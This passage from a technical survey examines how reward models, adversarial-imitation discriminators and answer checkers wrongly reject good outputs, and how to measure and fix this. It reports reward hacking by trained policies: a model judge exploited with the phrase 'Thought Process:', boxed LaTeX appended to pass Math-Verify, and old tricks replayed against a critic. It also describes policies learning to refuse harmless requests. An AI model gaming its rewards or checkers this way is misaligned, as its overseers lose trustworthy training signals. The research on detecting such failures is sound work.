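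The reward models gave each recording a progress score from 1 to 5. Jeung and colleagues counted a contradiction when the same recording received a failing score (1 or 2) under one paraphrase and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. The worst results mostly came from paraphrases that replaced an action with its intended result, or the reverse.

| Reward model | Recordings with a contradiction | Paraphrases that flipped the original verdict |
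|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 26% |
| GPT-5.1 | 30% | 10% |
| RoboReward-4B, trained specifically to score robots | 9% | 4.5% |

The first rate tends to rise with the number of paraphrases per recording, so only the second can be compared across tests of different sizes. A contradiction also doesn't show which score is wrong. To count underestimates, an auditor should keep only the recordings that people labelled as successes and count the paraphrases that receive a failing score.

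Rewrites can help repair a reward model too. During training, *reWordBench* (2025) penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The resulting models also became more robust to kinds of rewriting they weren't trained on. Developers who try this should hold back some kinds of rewrite for testing.

The main difficulty is making sure that the meaning stays the same, which is easy for a fraction and harder for an essay. The test also misses good behaviour that isn't a rewrite of anything in the starting set, such as a lift from the side when the set contains only lifts from above.

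### 4. Search for good outputs that score low

A fixed list of rewrites contains only the variations somebody thought of. A search guided by the objective's scores can find others.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, developed such a search, called REFORM, for language reward models. It starts from a prompt x with one response that people preferred and one that they did not. A policy trained on those preferences writes a new response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the search considers the policy's five most likely next tokens and chooses the token t that minimises

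r̂(x, response so far + t) − α · log π(t)

The first term favours a low reward. The second penalises tokens to which the policy π gives a low probability, which keeps the text readable. α sets the balance between the two terms. The 2025 paper has a plus sign before α, which would favour unlikely tokens. A later version, Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, corrects the sign. If the finished response is still good but scores below the response that people did not prefer, the search has found an underestimate.

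In tests on 512 examples from each of two datasets about helpful and harmless answers, REFORM found both bad responses with high scores and good responses with low scores. Random edits, and edits based on features likely to affect the reward, could find only the bad responses with high scores.

The responses this search finds still need human review. One prompt asked what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The preferred response in the dataset scored 3.23 and the other scored 0.73, while the search produced a refusal that scored −3.56. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini, a language model, to judge whether the new responses stayed harmless, and they count this refusal as an underestimate because it is harmless. But it is also rambling and full of garbled words, so a developer who wants helpful answers might think the low score is right.

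To repair the reward model, they generated such failures for 5% of the training pairs and retrained the model from scratch on the enlarged dataset. Robustness to padding, capitals, repetition and misspellings improved by 35–45% on average across two reward models, although robustness to capitals fell slightly. For the smaller model, accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. When they instead fine-tuned the existing model on the failures alone, accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, little better than guessing.

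The search needs access to the reward model's scores and the policy's token probabilities. With five candidates per token, a 200-token response takes 1,000 reward calculations. Because the search looks for extreme cases, its results can't be used to estimate a false rejection rate, and they don't show why a response scored low. For the robot arm, a similar search could vary the lighting and the angle of approach in a simulator and use the simulator to confirm that each lift succeeded.

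### 5. Let a few rejects through

Sometimes no judge can tell whether a rejected case is good, as when a lender refuses an applicant. The solution is to accept a small random share of the rejects and record the outcomes.

In the worked audit, accepting 2% of the 6,000 rejects would let 120 through. About 14 would be good, and each would stand for 50 rejects, which again gives an estimate of roughly 720 good rejects. With so few cases, the interval for the false rejection rate would widen to about 9–22%. The test would also let through about 106 bad rejects. In training, the equivalent is to let the robot arm occasionally try an action that its critic ranks low. Expert review or an isolated test environment is safer where accepting a bad reject could cause serious harm, as with a filter for dangerous requests.

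Learning theorists call this problem *apple tasting*, because a learner that discards an apple never finds out whether it was rotten. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filters as an example, since users often don't check messages marked as spam. It also describes an earlier result that limits the expected number of mistakes with random tasting. Suppose a learner that always finds out the truth makes at most M₊ false acceptances and M₋ false rejections. A version that finds out only about what it accepts, but accepts some items at random, can expect at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) mistakes over T items. If M₊ is 10, M₋ is 4 and T is 10,000, the limit rises from 14 mistakes to 410, or about 4% of the items. The result assumes that one of the rules available to the learner is always right.

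Random acceptance can miss rare categories, so the share accepted at random may need to vary by category. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) trains a classifier to predict when an expert would disagree with a simple rule. Normally, only predictions of disagreement are checked with the expert, so the method also consults the expert on a random sample of the cases where the classifier predicts agreement. Because the rule suggests some actions much more often than others, the method samples separately for each action. An auditor can likewise sample separately for each kind of request or answer.

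### 6. Repeat the tests as training proceeds

An objective's error rates depend on the outputs it scores, and training changes those outputs. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that worked without reference answers. The share of bad answers it correctly rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them grew stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A policy that moves on to harder problems could therefore face more false rejections from an unchanged checker. Gupta and Joshi took these measurements outside training, so the results show only that error rates could change this way during training.

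Developers can repeat the second test at regular intervals or send a share of rejects to a second checker throughout training. One method that Gupta and Joshi review uses about 10% of rejects to keep its estimate of the false rejection rate up to date.

An exact checker lets researchers track scoring errors at every step of training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a small language model against seven deliberately faulty checkers while an exact one scored every output. Exact scoring was possible because the task was to explain the decisions of access rules written as computer code.

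*Before the Model Learns the Bug* measures the gap between the average reward and the share of outputs that a stricter checker accepts. In the worked audit, the average reward is 0.40 and the true share of good answers is 0.452, a gap of about −0.05. False acceptances can cancel false rejections in this gap. If the audited checker had also accepted 520 of the bad answers that it rejected, the gap would be zero even though it still rejected 720 good ones. A log should therefore record both the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate.

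Each round should also rescore the known good examples from the first test and good outputs saved from earlier in training, to cover behaviour that the policy has dropped.

### When the judge is biased

A biased judge can seriously distort an audit of rejects, because most rejects are bad and even a small rate of false acceptance adds many apparent errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard statistical correction for language models that act as judges:

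θ = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of outputs that the judge calls good, and θ is the corrected share. The judge correctly labels a proportion q₁ of the good outputs and q₀ of the bad ones.

If the judge in the worked audit recognises 98% of good answers and 95% of bad ones, correcting for its errors lowers the estimated share of good answers among the rejects from 12% to 7.5% and raises the share among the accepted answers from 95% to about 97%. The estimated false rejection rate drops from 16% to about 10%, so the uncorrected audit overstated it by about half. If the judge recognised only 88% of bad answers, its mistakes could account for all 48 apparently good rejects.

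To estimate q₀ and q₁, people must label a set of outputs that the judge has also assessed. With 100 good and 100 bad outputs in that set, the interval around the 7.5% would run from about 1% to 13%. Most of this uncertainty comes from q₀, because the rejects are mostly bad. Under Lee and colleagues' formula for dividing up the labels, the set would instead have about ten bad outputs for every good one.

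It may be better to have people judge the rejects directly. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. With all seven, corrected model judgements gave an estimate no more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. One model did give a more precise estimate on another benchmark. A model judge helps most when about half of the outputs are good, which is rarely true of rejects.

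The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled set as in the audit. That assumption can fail if the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which compares training checkers with a stronger "golden" one, warns that agreement between them doesn't prove that either is correct. Auditors should therefore draw the labelled set from the rejects and choose a judge that works differently from the objective.

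### What to report

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and found that researchers rarely describe their checkers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. In October 2026 they proposed a reporting protocol with these main items:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Name, version and settings; the share of outputs that receive a verdict; the separate grader used for the final evaluation |
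| Checker errors | Both error rates, or Youden's index and its margin of error, measured on what the policy itself produces when training begins and again when it ends; whether the errors follow a pattern; attempts to fool model-based checkers |
| Training | A trusted reward alongside the training reward; the final and best versions of the policy; success in one attempt and in several; variation between runs |
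| Evaluation | More than one family of models; comparisons with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; benchmarks newer than the model; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without an answer key | The accuracy of the rewards as well as of the labels behind them |
| Data | Checks on the reference answers; filtering by true reward of any training examples taken from other models; published verdicts and code |

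The test includes a comparison with random rewards because a policy can improve even when its reward carries no information. In one reviewed study, random rewards raised a model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Better results after training therefore don't prove that a checker works. Reporting both of the checker's error rates is more useful here than reporting Youden's index, which doesn't show which error is larger.

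### Telling underestimation from exploitation

Developers need to know whether a learned reward is scoring outputs too low or too high, because accepting more outputs reduces false rejections but can make exploitation worse. Plotting the learned reward and a trusted reward on the same scale throughout training gives the clearest evidence. A plateau in the trusted reward doesn't show which error is present, because either can cause one.

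A loss of variety is also ambiguous, because the reward may be scoring good answers too low or bad answers too high. Gupta and Joshi report that one policy learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English. Another policy stopped answering the questions and exploited a model judge until 94% of its outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:".

To diagnose early quitting or refusals, a developer needs to compare the scores of a completed task and an abandoned one, or of a helpful answer and a refusal, and check which score is wrong. Both may be wrong, since scoring the good behaviour too low may lead a policy to take an overestimated shortcut.

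| Symptom | Underestimation | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward against trusted reward | The learned reward is lower, and the rejects include good outputs | The learned reward is higher, and the accepted outputs include bad ones |
| Trend during training | Both rise slowly or level off early | The learned reward keeps rising while the trusted reward stalls or falls |
| Variety of outputs | Narrows to good outputs in a form that the objective accepts | Narrows to a trick, such as an empty answer or a stock phrase |
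| Early quitting | The policy abandons tasks it could finish because continuing scores too low | The policy stops early because an unfinished task scores as a success |
| Refusals | The policy refuses harmless requests because helpful answers score too low | The policy refuses harmless requests because refusals score too high |

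## Training a discriminator that still recognises success

A discriminator often ends up scoring even successes near zero because it is still trained to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's after the policy has become good.

### How adversarial imitation works

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the best-known method, usually shortened to GAIL. It needs recordings of an expert but no reward. For the robot arm, it repeats three steps:

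1. The arm attempts the lift with its current policy, and the system stores the states it passes through.
2. Training adjusts the discriminator D to estimate the probability that a state came from the expert, using a mixture of expert states and stored ones.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, with r(s) = −log(1 − D(s)) as the reward.

The second step minimises the loss

L = E_expert[−log D(s)] + E_agent[−log(1 − D(s))]

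where E is an average over states from the expert or from the agent (the arm). The first term is large when expert states score low, and the second is large when the agent's states score high.

Papers differ on what D means. Ho and Ermon define it as the probability that a state came from the agent, and give the policy a cost of log D to minimise. That is the same reward with the labels reversed, but a developer who mixes the two conventions will reward the arm for looking unlike the expert.

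In theory, training ends when the policy behaves exactly like the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere. Ho and Ermon came close on a simulated humanoid, where GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried. Learning from camera images proved much harder. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to discriminators that separate expert from agent by features unrelated to the task.

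### How success comes to score near zero

Suppose the discriminator receives 100 expert states, all showing a successful lift, and 100 states from the arm, 50 of which show an equally good lift. If it uses only the object's position, it can't distinguish the expert's successes from the arm's. Of the 150 successes, 100 came from the expert, so the optimal score for each is 100/150, or 2/3. The arm's failures score near 0.

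Suppose the expert's recordings are slightly brighter than the arm's. A discriminator that uses brightness can score every expert state 0.99 and every state from the arm 0.01. Training tends to lead to this behaviour because it lowers the discriminator's loss, but the arm's reward for a good lift then falls from 1.10 to 0.01.

The advantage of using brightness grows as the arm improves. The losses below are totals over all 200 states.

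| Successes among the arm's 100 states | Best score for a success, using position | Reward for a success | Loss using position | Loss using brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 2.40 | 34 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 95 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 139 | 2 |

Żołna and colleagues describe the same drift. Early in training, the discriminator can separate the two sources using features that matter to the task or features that don't. As the agent improves, the task features become less predictive and the discriminator has to rely on the irrelevant ones. They add that the problem may be worse for robots than for image generators trained in a similar way, because a robot arm can't change the lighting, whereas a generator controls every pixel and could brighten its images.

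A discriminator can also tell the sources apart by memorising the demonstrations. A developer can detect this by scoring expert demonstrations held out of training, because a discriminator that has memorised its training demonstrations will score the held-out ones lower. This test doesn't detect reliance on brightness, because the held-out demonstrations are just as bright. To detect that, the developer also needs to score some of the arm's own attempts that a trusted judge has marked as successes.

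### Treating the policy's data as unlabelled

GAIL labels all of the policy's behaviour as negative examples, which is roughly right at the start of training and wrong by the end. Xu and Denil instead treat the policy's data as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Learning a classifier from known positives and such a mixture is called *positive-unlabelled (PU) learning*.

Let η be the share of successes in the policy's data. If every state had a label, the discriminator could minimise

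L = η · E_success[−log D] + (1 − η) · E_failure[−log(1 − D)]

The expert's demonstrations provide the successes for the first term. There are no labelled failures for the second, but the agent's data contain both kinds of state:

E_agent[−log(1 − D)] = η · E_success[−log(1 − D)] + (1 − η) · E_failure[−log(1 − D)]

Rearranging this, with the expert's states again standing in for successes, gives the missing term:

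(1 − η) · E_failure[−log(1 − D)] = E_agent[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_expert[−log(1 − D)]

In the example, η is 0.5. Suppose the discriminator gives every success 0.9 and every failure 0.1. The agent's average on the right is then 1.204 and the expert's share is 1.151. The difference is 0.053, which is half the loss of 0.105 on a failure, so the calculation recovers the loss on failures without anyone having to label them.

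A flexible network can abuse this formula. The discriminator that uses brightness gets an agent average of 0.01 and an expert share of 2.30, so its estimated loss on failures is −2.29. A real loss of this kind can't be negative. Xu and Denil therefore adopt a *non-negativity constraint* from earlier work on PU learning, which puts a floor under the estimate:

L = η · E_expert[−log D] + max(−β, E_agent[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_expert[−log(1 − D)])

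The slack β is zero or a small positive number that allows for noise in small batches. When the estimate for a batch falls below −β, the algorithm adjusts the discriminator to raise it, which counteracts the overfitting.

Because −log(1 − D) is also the reward, the constraint with β at zero requires the average reward for the agent's states to be at least η times the average for the expert's. A discriminator that scores everything the arm does near zero violates this constraint.

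Anyone implementing the method should use the loss above, because Xu and Denil's formula for this particular loss seems to swap the expert and agent data inside the maximum. The loss above matches their general formula and the version in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021).

The constraint controls how much reward the agent's states receive, but not which states receive it. The derivation assumes that the agent's successes look like the expert's, and a difference in brightness breaks that assumption. A discriminator could then satisfy the constraint by rewarding the arm's failures. Xu and Denil acknowledge that which states the discriminator rewards depends on the patterns the network learns most easily.

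### Results on walking, lifting and stacking

Xu and Denil tested the correction on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting the banana-shaped object, and stacking a red block on a blue one. The discriminator received only camera images, while the policy received exact positions and velocities, so that any difference in results would come from the reward. Policies trained on the true reward provided 50 demonstrations for walking, 50 for lifting and 200 for stacking. Each result is an average of five trials.

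Every version learned to walk almost as well as the expert. On lifting, plain GAIL overfitted from the start and the arm couldn't learn. To work on the two arm tasks, GAIL needed *data augmentation*, which randomly flips, crops and recolours the images. With the same augmentation, the PU version learned to lift faster than GAIL and came close to the expert. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The PU version also fell short of the expert there, but did much better than GAIL.

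The held-out expert test showed why. During training on the lifting task, Xu and Denil tracked the share of states that each discriminator classified as successes. GAIL's discriminator kept recognising the demonstrations it had trained on, but recognised fewer and fewer of the held-out ones. The PU discriminator recognised 100% of both. Both discriminators classified almost no held-out failures as successes, so the PU discriminator was not just labelling every state a success. It also classified more of the policy's own states as successes as the policy improved, ending near the assumed share of 0.5. This result is weaker evidence, because the constraint itself pushes the agent's scores up towards that share.

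The same correction can also lower rewards that are too high. In a second set of experiments, Xu and Denil trained a reward model on states with known rewards and added a discriminator to estimate whether each new state was similar enough to those states for the predicted reward to be reliable. They set the reward to zero when the discriminator's score was 0.5 or less.

| Reward on the lifting task | Main error |
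|---|---|
| Reward model alone | Much too high |
| With a discriminator that treats all the agent's states as negatives | Much too low |
| With a PU discriminator, η = 0.5 | Smallest error of the three |

The ordinary discriminator overfitted to the states with known rewards and rejected good new ones, so underestimation replaced overestimation. With the PU discriminator, the arm lifted about as well as one that learned from the true reward. Taking the lowest prediction from several reward models, another common precaution, helped at first on the walking task, but performance soon fell because none of the models was reliable in the new states.

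Xu and Denil also tested the case where the two sources differ systematically. After collecting the demonstrations, they changed the distractor blocks in the lifting task from 5 cm cubes to 4 × 4 × 8 cm blocks, so a discriminator could identify the source from the blocks alone. The PU versions still beat their ordinary counterparts, and the PU reward model stayed near the best possible performance. This result is encouraging because the difference violates the assumption behind the derivation, but the test covered only one kind of change on one simulated task.

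### Choosing the assumed share of successes

Xu and Denil kept η fixed throughout each run, although they note that it should increase as the policy improves. Let s be the true share of successes in the agent's data. If the discriminator uses only the object's position, then once s exceeds the fixed η, minimising the loss gives each success a score of η/s.

| True share of successes, s | Score for a success if η = 0.25 | Score for a success if η = 0.5 |
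|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

If η is too low, the discriminator underestimates success, and once s is more than twice η it classifies successes as failures. If η is too high, as a fixed value usually is at the start of training, the agent's few successes can't score high enough to satisfy the constraint. The discriminator then has to reward some failures or lower the expert's scores. A fixed η can therefore cause overestimation early in a run and underestimation later. The stored data include old failures, so s rises more slowly than the policy's current success rate, which delays the underestimation.

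The experiments fit this account. On the lifting task, the discriminator classified everything as failure when η was low and everything as success when it was high. At η = 0.5, it classified held-out successes and failures correctly, and the policy performed best.

The best value of η varies by task. Xu and Denil chose theirs by search, using 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. A developer without the true reward can't run the same search, because they have no score for comparing the resulting policies. The lifting result suggests they could instead choose the η that best separates a small set of known successes from a small set of known failures.

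### Limiting what the discriminator can learn

Other remedies keep GAIL's labels but make it harder for the discriminator to separate the two sources. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) converts each state into a noisy code and gives the discriminator only the code. Training penalises the code's *mutual information* with the state, meaning how much the code reveals about the state, and automatically adjusts the penalty's strength to hold this amount at a chosen limit. Distinguishing two equally common sources perfectly takes one bit of information, so a limit below one bit makes perfect separation impossible.

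The test used a simulated humanoid that learned each skill from a single motion-capture clip. The table gives the average joint-angle error, in radians, for three of the five skills.

| Reward | Backflip | Dance | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 1.31 | 0.17 |
| GAIL with noise added to the inputs | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| GAIL with a gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
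| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Handcrafted reward | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

A *gradient penalty* penalises sharp changes in the discriminator's output between similar states, so a slightly better attempt can earn a slightly higher reward. It helped on all three skills, but the bottleneck helped more on the backflip and the dance. When the humanoid learned to run from video, only the bottleneck worked. Peng and colleagues ran each motion-capture comparison three times, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

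Orsini and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, training more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks. They did not include the information bottleneck, so the evidence for its advantage comes mainly from the original paper. *Spectral normalisation*, which rescales the network's weights to cap how fast its output can change, performed best overall. Gradient penalties came close, as did two standard methods from ordinary machine learning: dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. On the four easiest tasks, discriminators without any of these methods did about as well.

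The PU loss was less impressive there, except on the two tasks with human demonstrations (opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand), where it beat spectral normalisation. Human recordings contain pauses and other habits that a policy can't reproduce exactly, which makes them easier to overfit to. The PU loss also depended heavily on the size of the discriminator's updates, and worked best when they were 100 to 300 times smaller than the policy's. An η of 0.7 worked well on most tasks, but it was the highest of the three values tested, so a higher one might have worked better. Removing the non-negativity constraint improved results on the hand tasks but worsened them on the walking and running tasks.

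Spectral normalisation is still in use. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, a 2025 robotics paper, reports that it appeared to improve stability and performance. On a real robot, weight decay also seemed to stabilise training, though neither effect was tested statistically.

Another approach is to use a very small discriminator. Orsini and colleagues found that smaller networks did better with human demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues tested an earlier proposal, a tiny discriminator on top of fixed image features. An agent trained with it could lift a block, but agents trained with larger discriminators and other safeguards did better.

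### Showing the discriminator what to ignore

All these limits restrict how much the discriminator can learn without controlling which features it learns. Żołna and colleagues argue that strong regularisation can therefore make matters worse. If brightness is easier to learn than the difference between a good lift and a bad one, a restricted discriminator may learn only brightness.

An alternative, TRAIL, gives the discriminator examples of what to ignore. The first frames of an episode show no useful behaviour, so any difference between the expert's first frames and the agent's must be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its loss on them, so it unlearns those differences.

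TRAIL also ends the agent's episodes early, restarting once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps successes rare in the agent's data, so GAIL's assumption that the agent's states are failures stays roughly true. In the earlier example, early stopping would keep the arm close to the case in the table's first row, where a success scores 0.91.

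With 100 human demonstrations per task, TRAIL reached expert level on four simulated tasks: lifting, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block. Early stopping alone did worse on all four and failed completely on insertion. In another test, the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations. GAIL got worse at lifting despite augmentation and early stopping, while TRAIL still solved the task.

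TRAIL depends on the designer choosing frames that show the irrelevant cue. If the designer chooses first frames, for example, they would not show a shadow that falls across the table only at the end of each demonstration. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) proposes a more automatic approach, which penalises a discriminator for relying on features that don't predict the expert consistently across the data.

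Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) compared these remedies directly in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. They had 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four robot-arm tasks, about a quarter of them successful. They used a small sample of the successes as demonstrations and left everything else unlabelled. As a baseline, they gave a reward of 1 to every demonstration state and 0 to every unlabelled state, as a completely overfitted discriminator would. The table shows the average total reward for two of the tasks, out of a maximum of 400.

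| Reward used for training | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Learned, with general safeguards only | 173 | 232 |
| Learned, with the PU loss | 214 | 257 |
| Learned, with TRAIL's first-frame constraint | 224 | 178 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The general safeguards were augmentation and training the reward model on only half of the unlabelled episodes before it scored all of them, so that it could not memorise every episode it would later score. Adding the PU loss helped on both tasks, whereas TRAIL's constraint helped on one and hurt on the other. The PU version was the best overall, although each result comes from only three training runs.

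For a discriminator that uses images, these results support starting with augmentation and adding the PU loss if the scores of held-out successes still fall. TRAIL's constraint is worth adding when the developer knows of a systematic difference between the expert's recordings and the agent's. If the inputs are joint angles and positions, spectral normalisation has the broadest support, unless the demonstrations come from humans, in which case the PU loss is worth trying.

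### Discriminators as rewards for language models

Developers have also begun to use discriminators to train language models, particularly on tasks with expert examples but no answer checker. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a single model as both the policy, which answers questions, and the discriminator, which they call a critic. The critic receives the policy's answer alongside an expert's, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie.

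On mathematics problems, the rewards were:

| Verdict | Reward for the discriminator | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Mistakes the policy's answer for the expert's | 0 | 1 |

The tie addresses the same problem as the PU loss, because it allows for the policy's answer being as good as the expert's. When the two answers are correct and identical, the policy can reliably earn 0.6, whereas without the tie the discriminator would have to guess and the policy would earn nothing about half the time.

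The tie option also creates a new way for training to collapse. Guessing earns the discriminator 0.5 on average, while declaring a tie earns 0.55, so a discriminator that can't distinguish the answers does best by always declaring a tie. Every answer from the policy then earns 0.6. The scores bunch near the middle of the scale instead of the bottom, and the policy has no differences in reward to learn from.

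Cai and colleagues observed this collapse when they made the discriminator give its verdict without reasoning first, and also when they stopped showing it answers from earlier in training. The policy seemed to exploit the second change by cycling through old tricks that the discriminator had forgotten. After about 300 steps the discriminator's performance swung widely, and eventually it output only ties.

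The discriminator settled at about 70% ties in a successful run, so frequent ties alone don't show that it has collapsed. A developer can test for collapse by pairing expert answers with answers known to be wrong and seeing whether the discriminator still prefers the expert's.

Removing any of the safeguards lowered the accuracy of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Version | Accuracy on mathematics problems |
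|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Discriminator judges each answer alone | 36.9% |
| No reasoning before the verdict | 35.9% |
| No answers from earlier in training | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points, so the benefit of ties could be due to chance. The evidence for keeping earlier answers and for reasoning first is stronger, especially because removing either also led to visible collapse.

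Two other methods have the discriminator score smaller pieces of reasoning. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) scores short slices, because errors are hard to locate in a chain of thousands of words. It trains the discriminator alongside the policy so that the scores adapt as the policy's behaviour changes. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns rewards for whole solutions, intervals or individual steps, and also uses them to choose among finished answers and to locate mistakes.

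A discriminator is still a weaker reward than an exact checker where one exists. Cai and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.5% on the mathematics problems, compared with 49.3% for the best alternative trained without a checker and 66.2% for training with one. On poetry, which has no checker, GPT-5 preferred their model's poem to the expert's in 25.0% of comparisons, compared with 5.9% for the best alternative of the same size.

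## When automatic checkers reject correct answers

A checker can reject correct answers even when its answer key is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that marks 12/36 as wrong because the key has 1/3. The usual training method compares the policy's answers to the same problem with one another, so the harm from a wrong rejection depends on how the checker marked the other answers.

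### How training uses the verdicts

The method is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). For each problem, it goes through four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers, often eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Training converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how well the answer did relative to its group.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

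The advantage is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.

Suppose three of eight answers are correct. If the checker marks all eight properly, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one has −0.77. If the checker rejects one of the three correct answers, the two it accepts each have an advantage of 1.73, and the rejected one has −0.58, the same as the wrong answers. Training then makes the rejected answer less likely, even though it is correct.

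The penalty for a single false rejection is largest on easy problems. When all eight answers are correct, a perfect checker gives them the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from them. If the checker rejects one, that answer's advantage is −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38 each. The policy therefore learns to avoid whatever set the rejected answer apart, such as its notation. Gupta and Joshi report that policies learn to work around such errors, for example by appending the LaTeX command for a boxed answer to pass Math-Verify.

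### When every answer scores zero

If the checker rejects the whole group, the mean reward is 0 and so is every advantage. The policy learns nothing from the problem, and the compute used to generate the eight answers is wasted. Some versions of GRPO discard such groups and sample other problems, but they still have to generate the answers first.

Let p be the policy's true success rate on a problem, f the false rejection rate and G the number of answers. If the checker accepts no wrong answers and its mistakes are independent,

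P(every answer scores 0) = (1 − p(1 − f))^G

If a model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will be wrong 17% of the time (0.8⁸). If the checker rejects 40% of correct answers, only 12% of answers earn a reward, and the share of groups with no reward at all rises to 36% (0.88⁸).

Sampling more answers helps if the rejections are independent. The share of groups that score all zeros then falls from 36% with eight answers to 13% with 16. But a checker that can't parse a problem's answer key may reject every correct answer to that problem. If this happens on 40% of problems and the checker makes no mistakes on the rest, 50% of groups of eight score all zeros, and 42% of groups of 16 still do. Real checkers seem to fall between these cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between rejections in the same group, where 0 would mean independent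 failures. Differences in difficulty between problems may explain part of that correlation.

### TinyV: how often it happens

The most detailed measurement comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and marked them with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. It rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two larger language models then reassessed these rejected answers and agreed that 87,000 of them (38.5%) were correct. In a manual check of 200 of those 87,000, 199 were correct.

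The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all the model's answers, as the paper's abstract describes it. The false rejection rate was much lower. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about 1 million, so roughly 774,000 were not among the 226,000 rejects. If the checker accepted all of these and they were correct, it wrongly rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct answers, or about 10%. The rate would be higher if many answers had failed the format test.

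The most common cause was ordinary language in the key or the answer. For example, the key might be "any odd number of participants" when the model wrote "odd". Differences in formatting, such as spaces and delimiters, came second. Differences in notation came third, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. Whether some of the paper's examples count as correct depends on how strict the designer wants to be. Its list of correct variants includes 1.3% where the key has 1.27%, and 85.71 where the key has 600/7.

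Xu and colleagues then examined training on 5,000 hard problems, with eight answers per problem. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, while the language models found none for 35%. So on about 15% of the problems, the policy gave at least one correct answer but received no credit. This gap narrowed later. By the end of training, at least one correct answer had been rejected for about half of the problems.

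### The learnability theorem

Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about how false rejections slow learning. They define *learnability* as the KL divergence between the policy before and after a training step, which measures how much the step changes the policy. According to the theorem, each step changes the policy more under true rewards than under rewards with false rejections.

The proof assumes that true rewards always give the higher success rate, and that this rate rises at every step but never doubles in one step. It also needs an unstated assumption that the gap between the two success rates stays constant. If true rewards take the policy from 30% to 32%, the faulty ones must take it from, say, 20% to 22%. Both runs then improve by the same amount per step, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that false rejections slow training. A larger change in the policy also isn't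 necessarily a larger improvement. The measured gap between 50% and 35% is better evidence of harm than the theorem.

### TinyV: a small second checker

Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, also called TinyV, with 1.5 billion parameters to recover correct answers that had been rejected. It reads the problem, the answer key and the policy's answer, and outputs "True" or "False". It runs during training only when Prime Verifier rejects an answer. The table shows the accuracy (%) of two policies trained with and without it, on problems that had already produced false rejections.

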